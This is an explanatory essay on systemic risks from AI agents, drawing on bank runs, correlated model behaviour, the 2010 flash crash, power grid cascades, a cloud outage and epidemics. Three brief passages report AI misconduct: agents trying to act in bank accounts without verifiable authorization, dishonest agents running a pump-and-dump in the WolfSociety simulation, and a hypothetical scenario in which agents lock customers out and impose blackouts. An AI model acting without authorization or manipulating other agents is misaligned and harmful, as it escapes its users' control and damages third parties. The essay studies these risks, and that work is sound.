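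If 25 people need their money early, the bank sells $27.50 worth of projects to pay them. The other $72.50 grows to $108.75, so the 75 who waited get $1.45 each, compared with $1.10 for those who withdrew early. But if everybody asks for money at once, the projects sell for $100, which covers only 90 withdrawals in full, and those at the back of the queue get almost nothing. Anyone who expects 73 or more people to withdraw does better to join them. Depositors' expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, whether they expect a run or not, even though the bank's projects are equally good in both cases. Deposit insurance helps prevent runs because insured depositors don't need to withdraw before the others.

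Banks rely on ordinary depositors being slow to move their money. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on November 16, 2026 that AI agents might detect signs of strain at a bank, or simply a better interest rate elsewhere, and move deposits automatically, which would leave banks and regulators less time to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Major banks had already caught agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorization. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion of deposits in one day in March 2023. Bill Foster, a member of the US House of Representatives, told regulators in June that with agents the bank's failure could have taken seconds instead of hours, according to Banking Dive.

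Deposit insurance would do less to stop agents that move money for a better rate, since a fully insured deposit can still earn more elsewhere. These withdrawals may force the bank to sell assets even if no depositor fears a loss. In Diamond and Dybvig's argument, each depositor's decision depends on what they expect the others to do. A shared model could affect these expectations, because an agent can predict fairly well from its own reasoning what other agents on the same model will do. This would stabilize the bank if the agents tend to leave their deposits in place, but could pull out most of its deposits if they tend to withdraw.

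Experts interviewed by the trade newspaper American Banker thought bank runs by AI agents were possible but unlikely any time soon. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, names technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as the obstacles. Both could weaken as more people delegate their banking to agents.

### How many independent agents there are

Forced selling and runs do most damage when many parties act together. One way to express how far they do so is to ask how many independent agents would be as varied as the actual population. If *n* agents make errors of equal size and any two agents' errors have correlation *r*, the effective number is

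*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*, but averaging correlated errors divides it only by *n*_eff. When *r* is 0, *n*_eff equals *n*. When *r* is 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a million to about 2. As *n* grows, *n*_eff approaches 1/*r*, so adding agents eventually reduces the variance very little, just as planting more of the same crop doesn't protect against a blight.

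Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured this correlation in language models. They gave seven models 64 trading situations that varied in the gap between price and fair value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They then removed the part of each model's decisions that the gap between price and fair value explained, and compared what was left. The variance of the average could not fall below 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model, however many models were included. This corresponds to an *r* of about 0.48, which means that averaging over any number of these models can reduce variance only about as much as averaging over two independent traders.

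More capable models were also more alike, whereas having the same developer made no significant difference. The finding about developers is fairly weak because seven models make only 21 pairs, and many of those pairs share a model. If it holds, replacing one company's model with another's would remove less of the correlation than one might expect. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) is consistent with this, since it reports that alternative models gave very similar recommendations, including more investment in shares and larger savings buffers than people choose.

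Agents with the same model can still act differently because their clients differ. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), asking for advice twice with an identical prompt changed the recommended share of stocks by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average. When a household gave a different answer to a question about its tolerance for risk, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points. Much of the variety in a population of financial agents therefore comes from what people tell them, whereas a market shock reaches all of them in the same form.

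Correlated behaviour can even make a market safer when the information traders share is accurate. Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market for one asset, in which language models traded alongside random traders while the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then dropped to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as the models did more of the trading. But the models amplified misleading information too. In another test, they all received the same eight comments each round, asserting that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only models trading, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders alone. One model's orders moved the price in the right direction 42 percent of the time, down from 100 percent when the comments were neutral.

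A single figure for *r* also doesn't show when members of a population behave alike, which matters for a bound on harm. A population that is moderately alike every day can have the same average correlation and the same *n*_eff as one that is independent on most days but identical on the one day when prices collapse. The second population is far more likely to sell everything at once.

### A market full of AI advisers

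In a study published in October 2026, Kohli examines what happens when many people let agents manage their savings. The simulated market contains 20 large American companies, with price movements taken from 8,312 days of real returns between 1990 and 2022. Each client has an agent that forms a view of each share, chooses a portfolio, runs a risk check and trades. The agents follow rules and are not language models, but Kohli sets the correlation of their views from measurements of real models, including measurements by Ross and colleagues.

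The effective number in this market can be worked out by hand. Kohli assumes that 40 percent of the variation in views comes from the individual client. Of the remainder, 48 percent is common to all models, and the rest is specific to the company that provides the model. The chance that two random clients use the same provider is 0.66, because one company had 80.5 percent of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. The correlation between two agents' views is therefore

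0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49,

and 1/0.49 is about 2.0. However many clients there are, their views vary no more than those of two independent investors. With the more even market shares found among business customers the figure is 2.7, and even an unlimited number of equal providers would raise it only to 3.5.

Kohli found that the concentration of models had almost nothing to do with market-wide selling, even in a market with two effective investors. When ten equal providers replaced the dominant one, the measure of severe selling changed by 0.2 percent, plus or minus 5 percent. Agents usually trade on a view that one share will do better than another, so they buy the first and sell the second. If all the agents agree, they crowd into the same few companies, but they don't sell the market as a whole.

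The simulated agents sell under fixed risk rules. Half cut their holdings when volatility rises, and 30 percent halve their holdings once a client has lost 15 percent from the peak. The same market moves trigger these rules on the same day, and the agents trade immediately. Depending on their share of the market, these constantly active agents caused selling 1.5 to 1.9 times as severe as an otherwise identical adviser that reviewed its clients once a month, on staggered dates.

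Concentration did matter when a single model was at fault. A false signal that reached only the dominant provider's agents lowered the market by up to 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers. Spreading clients among providers therefore protects against a faulty or compromised model, but it does little against a common shock that triggers everyone's rules. This qualifies Nagaraj and Lee's argument that shared exposure leaves a minimum level of risk, because the exposure that drives a general sell-off in Kohli's market comes from the rules wrapped around the models.

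Kohli also replayed past crises with agents added, and the results show that agents of this kind are most dangerous in a fast crash. In the crash of early 2020, the market index used in the study fell by 39.7 percent from its peak. With agents managing 10 percent of the market, the fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper. In the 2008 crisis, the index's lowest point was about 1.5 points higher with the agents than without them, because they sold early in the long decline and started buying again before it ended.

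Three changes together reduced the most severe selling by 63 percent at no measurable cost to the clients. The agents spread each trade over five days, used different thresholds in their risk rules, and faced a limit on their combined trading once it became unusually heavy. In the replay of 2020, these changes cut the additional fall from 8.6 points to 2.5, though the second figure is uncertain by about 2.5 points. The reduction in severe selling stayed between 59 and 70 percent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. Adding random noise to the agents' views to make them less alike did not help, and it multiplied their trading and cost the clients money.

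In this model, how strongly sales move prices determines whether selling by agents stays bounded. Kohli assumes that the effect grows with the square root of the amount on offer, as studies of real trading suggest, so each further sale lowers prices less than the one before and cascades tend to die out. If price falls were instead proportional to sales, and every agent used the risk rules, the worst five-day falls caused by the agents would grow from about 3 percent to 10.5 percent as their market share rose from 5 to 20 percent. The model also leaves out borrowing. Its agents invest their clients' own money, so none of them can go bankrupt and cause a lender to fail.

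### A minority that brings down the rest

The agents in Kohli's market react to prices and never exchange messages. *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which agents also talk to one another and some are dishonest. In the main experiment, the dishonest agents run a "pump and dump", talking up an asset so they can sell it to the others. The agents trade for 30 simulated days. The paper counts the society as collapsed if the manipulation reaches more than half of it and either the price is badly distorted or trading dries up.

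In the experiment, collapse was rare when few agents were dishonest, but became common within a narrow range as their share rose. In a society of 100 agents, the probability of collapse reached one half when 4.7 percent were dishonest. With 2,000 agents, 2.2 percent was enough, although the number of dishonest agents needed still rose from about 5 to 44. Over this range, a society ten times as large needed about six times as many dishonest agents to collapse. If the same pattern continued to a million agents, about 5,500 dishonest agents, or roughly half a percent, would be enough, but that society would be 500 times the size of the largest one tested.

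Doubling the average number of connections between agents lowered the threshold by 1.7 percentage points. Making agents more inclined to follow what others told them hardly changed it. How far a message traveled therefore mattered more than how much each recipient trusted it, a pattern closer to an epidemic than to a banking crisis. The threshold also depended on the kind of fraud. In a scheme based on fake trading volume, the society never collapsed, even when 12 percent of the agents took part.

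Most of the agents in this study also follow fixed rules, and language models control only a few. The harm is also deliberate, so these are not pure cases of emergent collective failure, although honest agents amplify it by passing the message on and trading on it. Kohli's agents can do damage without a malicious agent or any communication if they share a signal and follow similar rules.

### The flash crash of 2010

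Trading programs have already produced one sudden market collapse. On May 6, 2010, a U.S. investment company set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official report on what followed.

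High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, absorbed the first sales along with other investors, but they don't hold large positions for long. Kirilenko and colleagues count them among the market's intermediaries, whose combined net position never exceeded 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the seller wanted to sell. The high-frequency traders began passing the same contracts around. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49 percent of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

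The seller's program tied its sales to trading volume so that it would not overwhelm the market. That rule works only if volume shows how many people want to buy. Here much of the volume came from programs reselling to one another, so the rule could speed up the selling while real buyers were disappearing. The seller's program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and by then the standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* reports that share indices fell by 9 percent, and more than a trillion dollars of value vanished within half an hour.

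An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilized when trading resumed, and 23 minutes later the contract was back near its price before the fall. The disorder lasted longer in individual shares. Kirilenko and colleagues report that over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those of moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

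In their working paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made the market more volatile by the way they responded to the heavy selling. In the published article, they made the narrower claim that these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. The two findings are compatible, because a program can make a crash worse while trading exactly as it does on a quiet day. How far the big sell order was responsible is still disputed. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the seller had only posted offers and waited for buyers, but another analysis found that half of the seller's orders accepted whatever price was available.

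The crash is the nearest historical case to a failure among AI agents, and it was short because most of the mechanisms of a financial crisis were missing. No large bank failed, so no chain of unpaid debts began. The companies behind the shares were worth as much as they had been that morning, and investors who knew this could buy once they had time to look. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) doubts that investors will always be able to do this. He argues that people may be unable to understand or predict what AI agents do, which would make prices harder to interpret. He recommends keeping some markets separate so that people can fall back on them.

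Central banks are considering stronger versions of the five-second pause. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on June 30, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) warned that agents which respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. She raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty models, and described joint work with other institutions to identify which design features lead agents to herd. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

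These warnings are about the future. Breeden noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, and EconoTimes reports that Barr said in November that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. There is therefore no record yet of a crash caused by language-model agents trading with real money, and estimates of how bad one could be are based on simulations and older kinds of crisis.

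### How bad financial crises have been

*Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (Laeven and Valencia, 2018) counts 151 banking crises between 1970 and 2017. It defines a crisis as serious distress in a country's banks, such as runs or large losses, followed by heavy government intervention. It measures the damage by adding up the gap between actual output and its earlier trend over the first four years. In the median rich country, the gap comes to about a third of one year's output. This measure can exaggerate the damage, because the years before a crisis are often a boom that could not have lasted.

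*Recovery from Financial Crises* (2014), by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, measures losses from the previous peak in output per person rather than from the trend. It covers 100 systemic banking crises going back to the nineteenth century, and records how far output per person fell and how long it took to return to its peak. The average recovery took about eight years and the median about six and a half. In 45 of the crises, output began to recover and then fell again.

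The worst cases come from the Great Depression. Output per person fell by more than a quarter in the United States between 1929 and 1933, while thousands of banks closed and about a quarter of the workforce lost their jobs. In Chile, output per person fell by almost half. No recorded crisis comes close to the ceiling, which is a loss of all output. A list of 100 crises is longer than most lists of disasters, but by the record rule it supports 95 percent confidence that the worst case will not be exceeded for only about the next five crises. Even five is too many, because many of the 100 happened together in the early 1930s and after 2007 and are hardly separate events.

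None of these studies counts deaths, and the evidence on deaths is mixed. *Life and death during the Great Depression* (José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux, 2009) found that American life expectancy rose between 1929 and 1932, although suicides increased. Poorer countries have less protection, and Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady estimated in 2013 that the global financial crisis led to 28,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009. They inferred this from the usual relation between income and infant mortality, because nobody could observe which deaths the crisis had caused.

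The indirect toll may be far larger. In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022), Sebastian Doerr and colleagues found that after a big German bank failed in 1931, votes for the Nazi party rose more in cities whose firms had depended on it. Finance has one of the deadliest records of the five classes if even a small part of the Second World War's 73 million deaths is attributed to the Depression, and one of the mildest if none is. The statistics cannot settle this because they leave out harm that spread beyond finance.

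### Which agents share the mechanism

The match is strongest for agents that manage investments. They hold assets that others also hold, watch the same prices, and may follow rules that make them sell when prices fall. Such selling doesn't require debt, as the portfolio insurers of 1987 showed. If the owners have borrowed to invest, the agents' sales can also start a chain of defaults among people and firms. The record of banking crises would then apply almost directly, since the damage would come from the same banks and debts as before. The agents would mainly change how often crises start and how quickly they develop.

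One of the most important ways to contain a panic is for a central bank to lend to sound banks until the fear passes. Speed makes this harder because officials need time to decide which banks are sound, and they usually have a night or a weekend. If a run lasted only minutes, they would have to rely on rules written beforehand.

Financial crises are only a partial precedent for agents that move deposits or make purchases. These agents can drain a bank or make prices swing, as the electricity shoppers did, but they don't become insolvent themselves, and insurance or a limit on transfers can contain much of the damage.

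Financial crises are a poor precedent for agents that write code, send messages or run equipment. Such an agent has no equity for a loss to wipe out and no lender to demand repayment, so the arithmetic that turned a 1 percent fall into a sale of 19 doesn't apply. Correlation from shared models does apply, but only where the models are faulty or compromised, the case in which Kohli found that concentration mattered. The flash crash ended because underpriced shares attracted buyers seeking a profit, and their purchases pushed prices back up. Nobody earns a similar profit by restoring a deleted database, and a brief pause in activity doesn't bring back its contents.

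## Power grid failures: load pushed onto the parts still working

Agents that write code or run equipment may have no debts, but they share machines, and when one machine stops, its work can shift to the others. Power grids have long failed this way. Suppose five lines each bring 20 units of power to a city and can carry at most 24. If one line trips, meaning that a switch disconnects it to protect it, the other four have to carry 25 each. That is over their limit, so they trip too, and the city loses all its power even though every line had a fifth more capacity than it needed.

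If each line could carry 25, no more lines would trip after the first. The lines with a capacity of 24 would also hold if operators quickly cut off 4 units of demand, which engineers call load shedding. This would deliberately give up 4 percent of the supply to keep the other 96 percent. In general, if the parts that fail were carrying a fraction *f* of the load, the rest need spare capacity equal to *f*/(1 − *f*) of their current load to take it over. That is 25 percent when a fifth of the load has to move, and 100 percent when half of it does.

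When a power line fails, its load moves to the lines still working, and the fewer lines remain, the more each has to carry. The load doesn't shrink as it moves, whereas in a chain of unpaid debts each firm's capital absorbs part of the loss.

### Hubs and branching

Real networks carry much more on some parts than on others. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, assume that builders size each node in proportion to its ordinary use, so that its capacity is

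*C* = (1 + α)*L*,

where *L* is the normal load and α the spare margin. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit along the shortest path, and a node's load is the number of paths through it. Motter and Lai remove one node, recalculate the paths, remove every node that is now over capacity, and repeat until the rest can cope. In networks of about 5,000 nodes with a few very busy hubs and a margin of 20 percent, removing the busiest node cut off more than 3,000 others. Removing a random node usually did little, because most nodes carry little. Networks in which every node had the same number of links suffered no cascades even with a margin of 5 percent.

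Electricity divides among all the available lines rather than taking the shortest path, and the next line to fail may be far from the last. The model's figures are therefore a rough guide to real grids. The model may describe data networks better, since they send traffic along chosen routes.

A simpler account leaves out the layout of the network. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) treats a cascade as a branching process, in which each failure causes a random number of further failures. The average of that number is the branching ratio, λ. As with price falls under forced selling, the expected total number of failures is 1/(1 − λ) times the initial number. A single failure leads to an average total of 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When λ reaches 1, the critical point, only the size of the network limits the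 average.

Cascade sizes are spread very unevenly around these averages. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, as is standard, 37 percent of cascades at the critical point end with the first failure, but about 8 percent exceed 100 failures and 0.8 percent exceed 10,000. Raising the threshold a hundredfold makes cascades above it only ten times rarer, which is a power law with a tail index of 0.5.

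### Do grids stay near the critical point?

Dobson, Carreras and the physicist David Newman suggested that economics keeps the branching ratio close to 1, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence, according to *Blackouts Ahead on Our Unruly Power Grids* by the journalist Fairley (2013). Spare capacity costs money, so operators allow more power onto the same lines as demand grows. Each failure is then more likely to overload something else. After a large blackout, engineers strengthen the grid and the ratio falls, but growing demand slowly uses up the new spare capacity. In their theory, the grid behaves like a growing sandpile, which collapses whenever it gets too steep.

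In support of this view, Carreras, Dobson and colleagues (2002) found in *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model* that simulated grids operating near critical points can produce power-law tails like those of real blackouts. But other mechanisms can also produce power laws. In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) argue that blackouts get their heavy tail from cities, whose sizes also roughly follow a power law. When lines fail, a grid breaks into separate islands, and an island without enough generation has to cut off customers. The shortage is proportional to the island's population, which depends mostly on its largest city. In their simulations, the heavy tail disappeared when they replaced realistic city sizes with more even ones.

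They also simulated failures on a model of the German grid. Even when lines could run at up to 90 percent of their emergency limits, 90 percent of the blackouts came from a single disconnection. A branching process would instead build a large blackout from many small steps. The German model supports only part of their explanation, because it has fewer than 600 nodes, too few to reproduce the power law.

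The two theories imply very different bounds. A critical branching process has a tail index of 0.5 and an infinite average size, but Nesti and colleagues point out that studies of the largest real blackouts, including one by Carreras, Newman and Dobson, indicate a finite average. Nesti and colleagues find very similar indices for American blackouts and cities, and use 1.37 for cities in their simulations. If blackouts have the same index, the one-in-1,000 blackout is about 5.4 times the size of the one-in-100 blackout. With an index of 0.5, it would be 100 times the size. The data are stronger evidence against an index of 0.5 than for the role of cities, and Clauset and colleagues found that a log-normal curve is also a plausible fit for blackout sizes.

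The dispute affects what one would need to measure for AI agents. If the tail comes from how failures spread, the most important quantity is the branching ratio among agents. If it comes from unequal city sizes, the most important quantity is how unevenly users are distributed among providers of models and servers. Nesti and colleagues also doubt that stronger lines would make the largest blackouts much rarer, and suggest helping customers get through a blackout with local generation and storage.

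### Ohio, August 2003

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, the alarm software of FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stopped working, and for more than an hour its operators didn't realize how much of their grid they were losing. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) says that between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines touched trees and short-circuited, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Their power moved to smaller lines, which overheated, sagged and began to fail. At 4:05:57 a fourth major line, loaded to about 120 percent of its rating, tripped. Within seven minutes, 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down, in an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand.

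The Task Force concluded that dropping 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped could have averted the blackout. That is 2.4 percent of the load eventually lost in the blackout. But FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding, and its operators didn't know they needed to shed load.

Safety devices made the cascade much faster. The relay on the fourth line was meant to detect short circuits, but it could not tell a heavy overload at low voltage from a distant short circuit. Another thirteen important lines tripped on similar settings in less than five minutes. Without those settings, the overloaded wires might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something, perhaps long enough for operators to act. Every relay worked as its owner had set it. The fixed risk rules in Kohli's simulated market did similar damage because they too protected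 each party by making it withdraw when that hurt the others most.

Disconnections also helped to end the cascade. Once enough lines had tripped to cut the northeast off from the rest of the grid, the blackout could not spread further. Most of New England kept its power because it formed an island with enough generation of its own. Distance weakened the disturbance too, and denser networks with higher voltages absorbed it.

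Some parts of the United States had no electricity for four days, and estimates of the U.S. cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated about 90 excess deaths in New York City. Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent (with a 95 percent range of 28 to 287) and deaths from disease by 25 percent (12 to 41). The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists possible reasons, including stopped elevators, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

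### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in Europe's first blackout caused by an uncontrolled rise in voltage. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators, published an expert panel's final findings in March 2026. The panel found that many factors combined to cause the rise, including weak voltage control and generators that disconnected too readily.

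The slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describe the feedback loop. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When the voltage gets too high, they disconnect to protect themselves, which stops the absorption and raises the voltage further. Operators' earlier measures to calm oscillations in the grid had already raised the voltage somewhat. At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, followed by 928 megawatts within about a second. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its ordinary connections to France and Morocco. Nobody could have intervened by hand in so short a time, and the equipment for lowering the voltage needed manual switching.

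Automatic load shedding, which could have averted the 2003 blackout, began in both countries but could not stop this collapse, because the lines had too much voltage rather than too much load. Lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage, so cutting off customers does not fix the original problem. The five-line example would have been a poor guide to this blackout, even though both belong to the same reference class.

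Spain's renewable generators contributed to the blackout because they didn't adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed. Early commentary often blamed solar and wind power, but *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, rejects the idea that too much renewable energy was the cause. Nearly 60 million people live in the affected area, and the last to get power back waited about 17 hours. The trade site Digital Substation puts the lost load at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal.

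Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used death records from before the blackout to estimate how many people would have died anyway. It found 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95 percent range of 28 to 300. It found no clear excess in Portugal, and none in Spain over the whole week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that the blackout shortened their lives by only days.

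### The worst blackouts and the ceiling

The Iberian blackout cut off about as much load as the August 1996 blackout in western North America, which Dobson and Carreras put at 30,390 megawatts and 7.5 million customers. The 2003 blackout cut off twice as much. The largest on record by population hit an area of India home to more than 600 million people in July 2012. Blackouts have reached a large share of a continent, but the excess deaths in New York and Spain number in the tens or hundreds.

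A cascade of overloads cannot spread beyond the lines that carry it, so a single blackout can be no larger than the interconnected grid where it starts. Europe's grid, which ENTSO-E calls the largest in the world, covers 36 countries. The 2025 blackout was far smaller than that, and the rest of Europe's grid had no significant disturbance. The size of the grid limits how many people lose power, but deaths also depend on how long the outage lasts. Two unconnected grids could also fail together if both relied on the same faulty software. Agents that share a model could cause this kind of failure, and the physical limits of a grid would not contain it.

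### When cloud services fail

The closest cases in computing are outages at cloud providers, which rent servers and software to other companies. On October 19 and 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted services including Slack and Snapchat for over 15 hours, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). The fault began when two automated programs interfered with each other.

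AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that a program kept the network addresses of a widely used database up to date, and that AWS ran three independent copies of it so that the failure of one would not matter. Before installing a list of addresses, each copy checked once that its list was newer than the current one. One copy was unusually delayed after passing this check. During the delay, a second copy installed a newer list and started deleting outdated ones. The first copy then replaced the newer list with its old one, which the second copy deleted because it was outdated. This left the database with no address, so no program could find it.

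This was a small emergent failure, since each copy followed its instructions, but the programs were ordinary software with fixed rules, not AI agents.

Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but the disruption continued for almost twelve more. Servers had lost their registration with the system that manages them, and all of them had to register again. The queue was so long that registrations expired before the system could complete them, and each expired attempt went back into the queue, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

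Such a queue doesn't clear by itself. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute and normally receives 90. After a ten-minute outage, 900 requests are waiting, so a new one has to wait nine minutes. If requests expire after five minutes, the service spends all its time on expired requests while their senders submit them again. This can continue indefinitely at a level of demand the service handled easily before the outage. AWS recovered by limiting new work and restarting machines to empty their queues.

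Later in the outage, automatic health checks kept removing working equipment from service, much as relays did in the 2003 blackout. This happened because new servers were joining before their network connections were ready. The removals reduced the available capacity until engineers switched off the automatic removal. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity these checks can remove at once.

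### Agents as load

Agents that share servers, queues and rate limits can fail in much the same way. When some machines fail, their work moves to the machines still running, and retries add to the load. Agents built on the same model may also retry at the same moment or choose the same alternative, as the electricity shoppers did. The overload is worse when the provider that fails is much larger than the others. By Kohli's figures, one company has 80.5 percent of the world's chatbot use, so if its service failed and every user switched, the remaining providers would face about five times their normal load.

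Two works use invented scenarios to explore how such a failure could reach physical infrastructure. In *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, from Schneier on Security, companies' agents respond to an outage in 2028 by renting servers at other clouds. Agents there mistake the flood of requests for an attack and lock customers out. Other companies fall back on their own machines, and the extra demand for electricity leads utilities' agents to impose blackouts. The first step follows from the arithmetic of the five lines, but the later ones depend on how much authority companies give their agents. The Fraunhofer study *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* considers a power grid run partly by AI, where the dangers include herding among agents that trade electricity.

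Power grid failures are a much weaker precedent where people can drop the demand. An overloaded provider can refuse requests without damaging its machines, and an agent that was summarizing documents can wait until morning. Electricity customers have less choice, because a ventilator or an elevator needs power at once. Agents that dispatch ambulances or control equipment would also need immediate service, and refusing their requests could cause harm. Shedding load would also fail if the agents that withdrew had been keeping the system stable, as the Spanish generators had.

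An outage can also hinder its own repair. In the AWS outage, some of the company's internal tools depended on the failed database, and engineers had to restore those tools before recovery could proceed. If companies rely on AI agents to repair their systems, an outage of the model those agents run on could also stop the repairs.

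## Epidemics: harm that copies itself

A person who passes on influenza still has it, whereas the load on a failed power line moves to other lines. A pathogen copies itself in every host, so the thousandth patient can be as ill as the first. Health officials cannot shed load, an option the operators in Ohio had in 2003. The spread ends when too few people can still catch the pathogen, or when people stop meeting.

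### How many people catch it

The standard model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. If *s*, *i* and *r* are their shares of the population, and people mix at random, then

*ds*/*dt* = −β*si*,

*di*/*dt* = β*si* − γ*i*,

*dr*/*dt* = γ*i*.

Here, if everybody else is susceptible, β is the number of people one patient infects per day, and the reproduction number, *R*, is the average number one patient infects over the whole illness. *R* equals β/γ, where γ is the share of patients who recover each day. If the average patient infects 0.4 people a day for five days, *R* is 2.

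As people recover and become immune, each patient meets fewer people who can still catch the disease and infects only *Rs* people on average. The number of patients grows while *s* is above 1/*R* and shrinks once *s* falls below it. The immunity threshold, the share of people who must be immune to prevent an epidemic, is therefore 1 − 1/*R*.

To find how many people catch the disease in total, divide the first equation by the third. This gives *ds*/*dr* = −*Rs*, so *s* = exp(−*Rr*) if almost everyone is susceptible at the start. At the end nobody is infected. If *z* is the share of people who have had the disease, then *r* = *z* and *s* = 1 − *z*, which gives the final-size equation

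*z* = 1 − exp(−*Rz*).

| Reproduction number *R* | Immunity threshold | Share eventually infected, *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |
| 6 | 83% | 99.7% |

The last column is higher than the threshold because an epidemic doesn't stop when it reaches the threshold. With an *R* of 2, the number of patients peaks once half the population has caught the disease, but those patients go on to infect others, and the total reaches 80 percent. Vaccinating half the population beforehand would prevent the epidemic. When *R* is below 1, each case leads to an average total of 1/(1 − *R*) cases, the same formula as for small cascades on a grid.

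Once a disease is highly contagious, the death toll depends much more on its fatality rate than on any further increase in contagiousness. Doubling *R* from 3 to 6 raises the share infected only from 94 to 99.7 percent, whereas doubling the fatality rate doubles the deaths. The model often overestimates the spread because frightened people avoid one another and many people have few contacts to begin with.

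### The worst epidemics on record

The Black Death is the deadliest epidemic listed in Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020). They give a range of 75 to 200 million deaths, and the midpoint is 35 percent of the world's population at the time. That is almost twice the share killed by the worst war in their earlier data. But the range comes from popular lists on the web, and there was no continent-wide count of deaths in the fourteenth century.

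In 2022, Adam Izdebski and colleagues used ancient pollen from 261 sites in Europe to study the Black Death's toll. If half the population had died everywhere, abandoned fields should have turned to pasture and forest everywhere. They found that farming declined sharply in some regions and grew without interruption in others. The Black Death was devastating in some places, but estimates that apply those losses to the whole continent are probably too high.

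Estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic also vary widely. Niall Johnson and Juergen Mueller estimated in 2002 that it killed about 50 million people, and perhaps as many as 100 million. Peter Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated 17.4 million in 2018. These figures range from about 1 percent to more than 5 percent of the world's population at the time, which was about 1.8 billion.

William Msemburi and colleagues, working with the World Health Organization, estimated in 2023 that there were 14.8 million more deaths in 2020 and 2021 than would have been expected without the COVID-19 pandemic. That is nearly three times the number of COVID-19 deaths that countries reported, but only about 0.2 percent of humanity.

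### How heavy the tail is

Cirillo and Taleb's list contains 72 epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19 in April 2020. They fitted the tail of the distribution to the 25 that killed more than about 200,000 people, using the same transformation they had applied to wars. The tail index is about 0.62, close to their figure for wars and low enough that the average would be infinite without a ceiling on deaths. With the world population as the ceiling, they estimate an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with a plain average of 13.9 million.

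They tested the result by randomly changing every death toll by up to 20 percent, 10,000 times, and the tail index always stayed below 1. That range is small compared with the real uncertainty, since the high estimate for 1918 is almost six times the low one. Their list also ends too early to measure COVID-19, which it records at 133,500 deaths, below the threshold. At 14.8 million deaths, COVID-19 would rank sixth on the list by total and fourteenth by share of the population.

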